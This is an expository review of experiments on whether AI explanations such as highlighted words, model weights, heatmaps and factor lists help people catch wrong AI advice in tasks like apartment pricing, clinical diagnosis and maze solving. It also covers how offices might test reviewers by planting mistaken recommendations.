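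The quality of the explanations was probably not the cause. For reviews, participants who saw phrases chosen by one of the researchers did no better overall than those who saw words picked by LIME. For the law questions, people wrote all the explanations, giving a supporting argument for each answer. A well-written argument for a wrong answer may be more dangerous than a poor one.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlighted words were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing some obvious ones. Participants got immediate feedback after every review, which a loan officer or social worker rarely gets.

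Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied mistakes in more detail by asking people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first of their four experiments, 1,250 participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some got a model that used only two, bathrooms and floor area, and others got one that used all eight. Half of those with a model could see how much weight it gave each fact. The two models made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

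People with the visible two-factor model were best at predicting its output, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-factor model did. On average, they would have done better by copying the model's estimates than by adjusting them.

One apartment tested whether participants would notice a serious mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the estimate by $700,000. People with a model priced the apartment higher than people without one. Those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated estimate than those who couldn't, and a second experiment with 750 new participants found the same. The weights made it easy to see why the estimate was so high, but apparently drew attention away from how odd the apartment was.

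### Clinicians with good and bad models

Most of these participants were students or online workers, and experts might use explanations better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

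One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. This gave the clinicians evidence that the model was relying on the wrong features, but most of the damage remained.

| Task | Accuracy alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
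|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, online workers | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans, neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them (95% interval 4.9 to 13.2), so heatmaps didn't undo all of the harm. The difference of about 2 points was not significant, but the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, because the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better.

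A heatmap is harder to interpret than a named factor. A doctor has to see the highlighted bones, realise that the model is responding to bone density, and connect that with age. With a list that included "age over 80", the doctor could skip those steps and might notice the bias more easily, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a list. It could also mislead doctors, because pneumonia is common in old people and age would look like a sensible reason.

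The figures for brain scans come from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review that rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. The prediction improved their accuracy significantly, but adding the heatmap did not. Another compared three kinds of explanation with 118 people who weren't clinicians. Examples of how an image would have to change to alter the AI's answer scored better than LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the ratings don't show whether these people would have caught more mistakes.

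Some favourable results come from tests in which the AI gave no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the study included only cases in which the AI was right, so a participant who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored full marks. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

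### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations reduce over-reliance in some experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept an AI's answer unchecked are often choosing to save effort. People may reasonably skip an explanation that takes as much work to read as the task takes to do, but more of them will check the answer if the explanation makes checking much easier than starting from scratch.

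They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was usually right four times in five. It explained its choice by highlighting a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large ones, which were tedious to solve, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, improved accuracy.

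Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right, up") removed the benefit because the directions took so much effort to follow. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Explanations can apparently help people reject bad advice when the mistake is easy to see.

In one study, people also relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent. If an AI is wrong about one maze in five, a person who checks every answer and corrects the mistakes earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate, but only 0.2 cents more at the lower one. A reviewer whose office measures her only by how many cases she closes has a similar reason not to check.

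*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Finding a way through a maze takes a long search, but checking a proposed path only requires following it. Similarly, a person can quickly check a factual answer against a passage from a trusted source.

They collected 29 results from earlier studies. People with explanations clearly outperformed both people working alone and the AI in only five of them, and all five explanations allowed this kind of checking. Eighteen results concerned lists or highlights of important factors, and 17 of those showed no complementary performance. The other was the review study by Bansal and colleagues, in which showing the AI's confidence without highlights worked just as well.

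The pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory, but their paper isn't a meta-analysis. They judged which explanations allowed checking when the results were already available, and there were only five successes. They also count a study as a failure if the team doesn't beat the AI alone, even if the explanations helped people catch more of its mistakes.

Fok and Weld's argument helps identify when a top-factor list could work. If a bank's policy is to refuse anyone with an undischarged bankruptcy, listing "undischarged bankruptcy" nearly proves the refusal correct, and the officer only has to confirm the entry in the file. But if the model is forecasting whether someone will repay, no entry in the file can show whether the forecast is right. Many of the failures in their collection involved such forecasts, for example whether a defendant would reoffend.

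A list can still speed up part of the review when the decision is a forecast. The officer can check two entries in minutes instead of reading the whole file, and may find that one is wrong or belongs to another customer. This checks the data but doesn't test the forecast itself. The studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues used cases in which the facts were correct but the AI judged them badly, so their results don't show how well a list would help with data errors.

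Fok and Weld go further and call faithfulness largely irrelevant to decision performance. That makes sense for a maze, where a valid path proves the answer however the AI found it, but not for an officer looking for a wrong entry that changed a decision. If the list names factors the model didn't use, she will spend her time checking entries that didn't affect the decision.

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, tested something close to the rule-based case on eight insurance adjusters, whose full-time job is to decide who was at fault in accidents. For half of the claims, the adjusters saw the AI's prediction and the sentence that most influenced it. They took an average of 110 seconds on those claims and 123 seconds on the others. Five adjusters were faster with the AI and three were slower.

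With so few people, the 13-second difference may be chance. The difference also can't be attributed to the sentence, because nobody saw the prediction without it. The adjusters were almost always right. The only mistake came from someone who disagreed with the AI when it was correct, so the pilot provides no evidence about over-reliance.

### Choosing what to show

The research gives only partial guidance on how to present a list, though some of it bears on length. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand, or how it would change if an input changed. The more operations the model required, the less accurate people were. In the first two apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors, both in predicting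 the model's output and in estimating prices.

Both findings favour showing less, but the studies changed the model as well as the display. Neither compared a list of three factors with a list of ten from the same model, so they don't support a particular number of factors. An office could start with three or four and keep the rest behind a button, as the Colorado child-protection tool did with everything after the tenth. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them.

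Indirect evidence suggests that it helps to show reviewers whether each factor raised or lowered the risk. The LIME lists that helped the students in Hase and Bansal's study included signed weights, but no group saw the same lists without them. Showing direction can also help reviewers spot questionable factors. The Colorado participant who doubted that missing birth dates could make a child safer noticed the oddity only because the tool marked them as lowering the risk, rather than just listing "Parents' birth dates".

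Bansal and colleagues tested evidence on both sides more directly. They showed some participants the words for and against the AI's recommendation, and showed others both sides only when the AI was unsure. On uncertain cases, both displays made people less likely to agree with the AI than one-sided highlighting did. Final accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. The doubt may still be useful to a reviewer who can pass the case to a colleague.

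The last apartment experiment, with 800 people, comes close to testing whether a display should show what the model left out. It used only the two-factor model, which ignored bedrooms. Participants who saw a message in red about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms moved further from the model's inflated price than those who didn't. Among those who saw the message, seeing the model's weights no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the message to flag unusual cases, but it also directed people to a fact missing from the model.

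A loan display could do the same with a line such as "The model did not use the letter from the applicant's employer." The line would take up little space and would direct the officer to evidence that only she can weigh. Someone still has to decide which omissions to mention, since most of what a model does not use is irrelevant.

A common suggestion is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's, but the evidence for it is mixed. In their third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked all 1,000 participants for their own estimates before introducing the model. People who could see the model's weights were then no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who couldn't. But the researchers didn't randomly assign some people to estimate first, so judging whether that helped means comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

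Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on related measures, such as making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. With these measures, people accepted less of the wrong advice, but also less of the correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an office that chose its display based on reviewers' preferences might reject the most effective one.

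A reviewer's first judgement may also become less independent over time. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-factor model soon gave estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned its prices per bathroom and square foot. A loan officer who reads "missed payment" at the top of hundreds of lists may likewise start to weigh missed payments as the model does. Her first judgement would then agree with the model more often, but it would not be a separate check.

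### Testing reviewers with planted mistakes

Reviewers' opinions of a list can't replace a test of what they do with it. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted a model's behavior better with explanations they had rated highly. Most of the 50 people who evaluated Filtered Decision Logs approved of them, but without facing a wrong recommendation. An office can learn more by mixing cases with known mistakes into the normal work and comparing reviewers who have the list with reviewers who don't.

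Waiting for real mistakes would take too long. A test needs about 95 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 40% to 60%, as in the loan officer example. If the model is wrong in 5% of live cases, that means about 1,900 cases per group, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each. Planting cases with wrong recommendations takes far less work, although reviewers may become more careful if they know about them.

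The office could also plant false lists. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test of this in ten cases where doctors chose insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions, had experts confirm that the results made no clinical sense, and showed them to the doctors without telling them that anything was wrong. The doctors had already chosen a dose alone and then with the AI's suggestion, so the researchers could see what the false list added. If a bank's officers accept as many recommendations with shuffled lists as with real ones, they are probably responding to the presence of a list rather than its contents.
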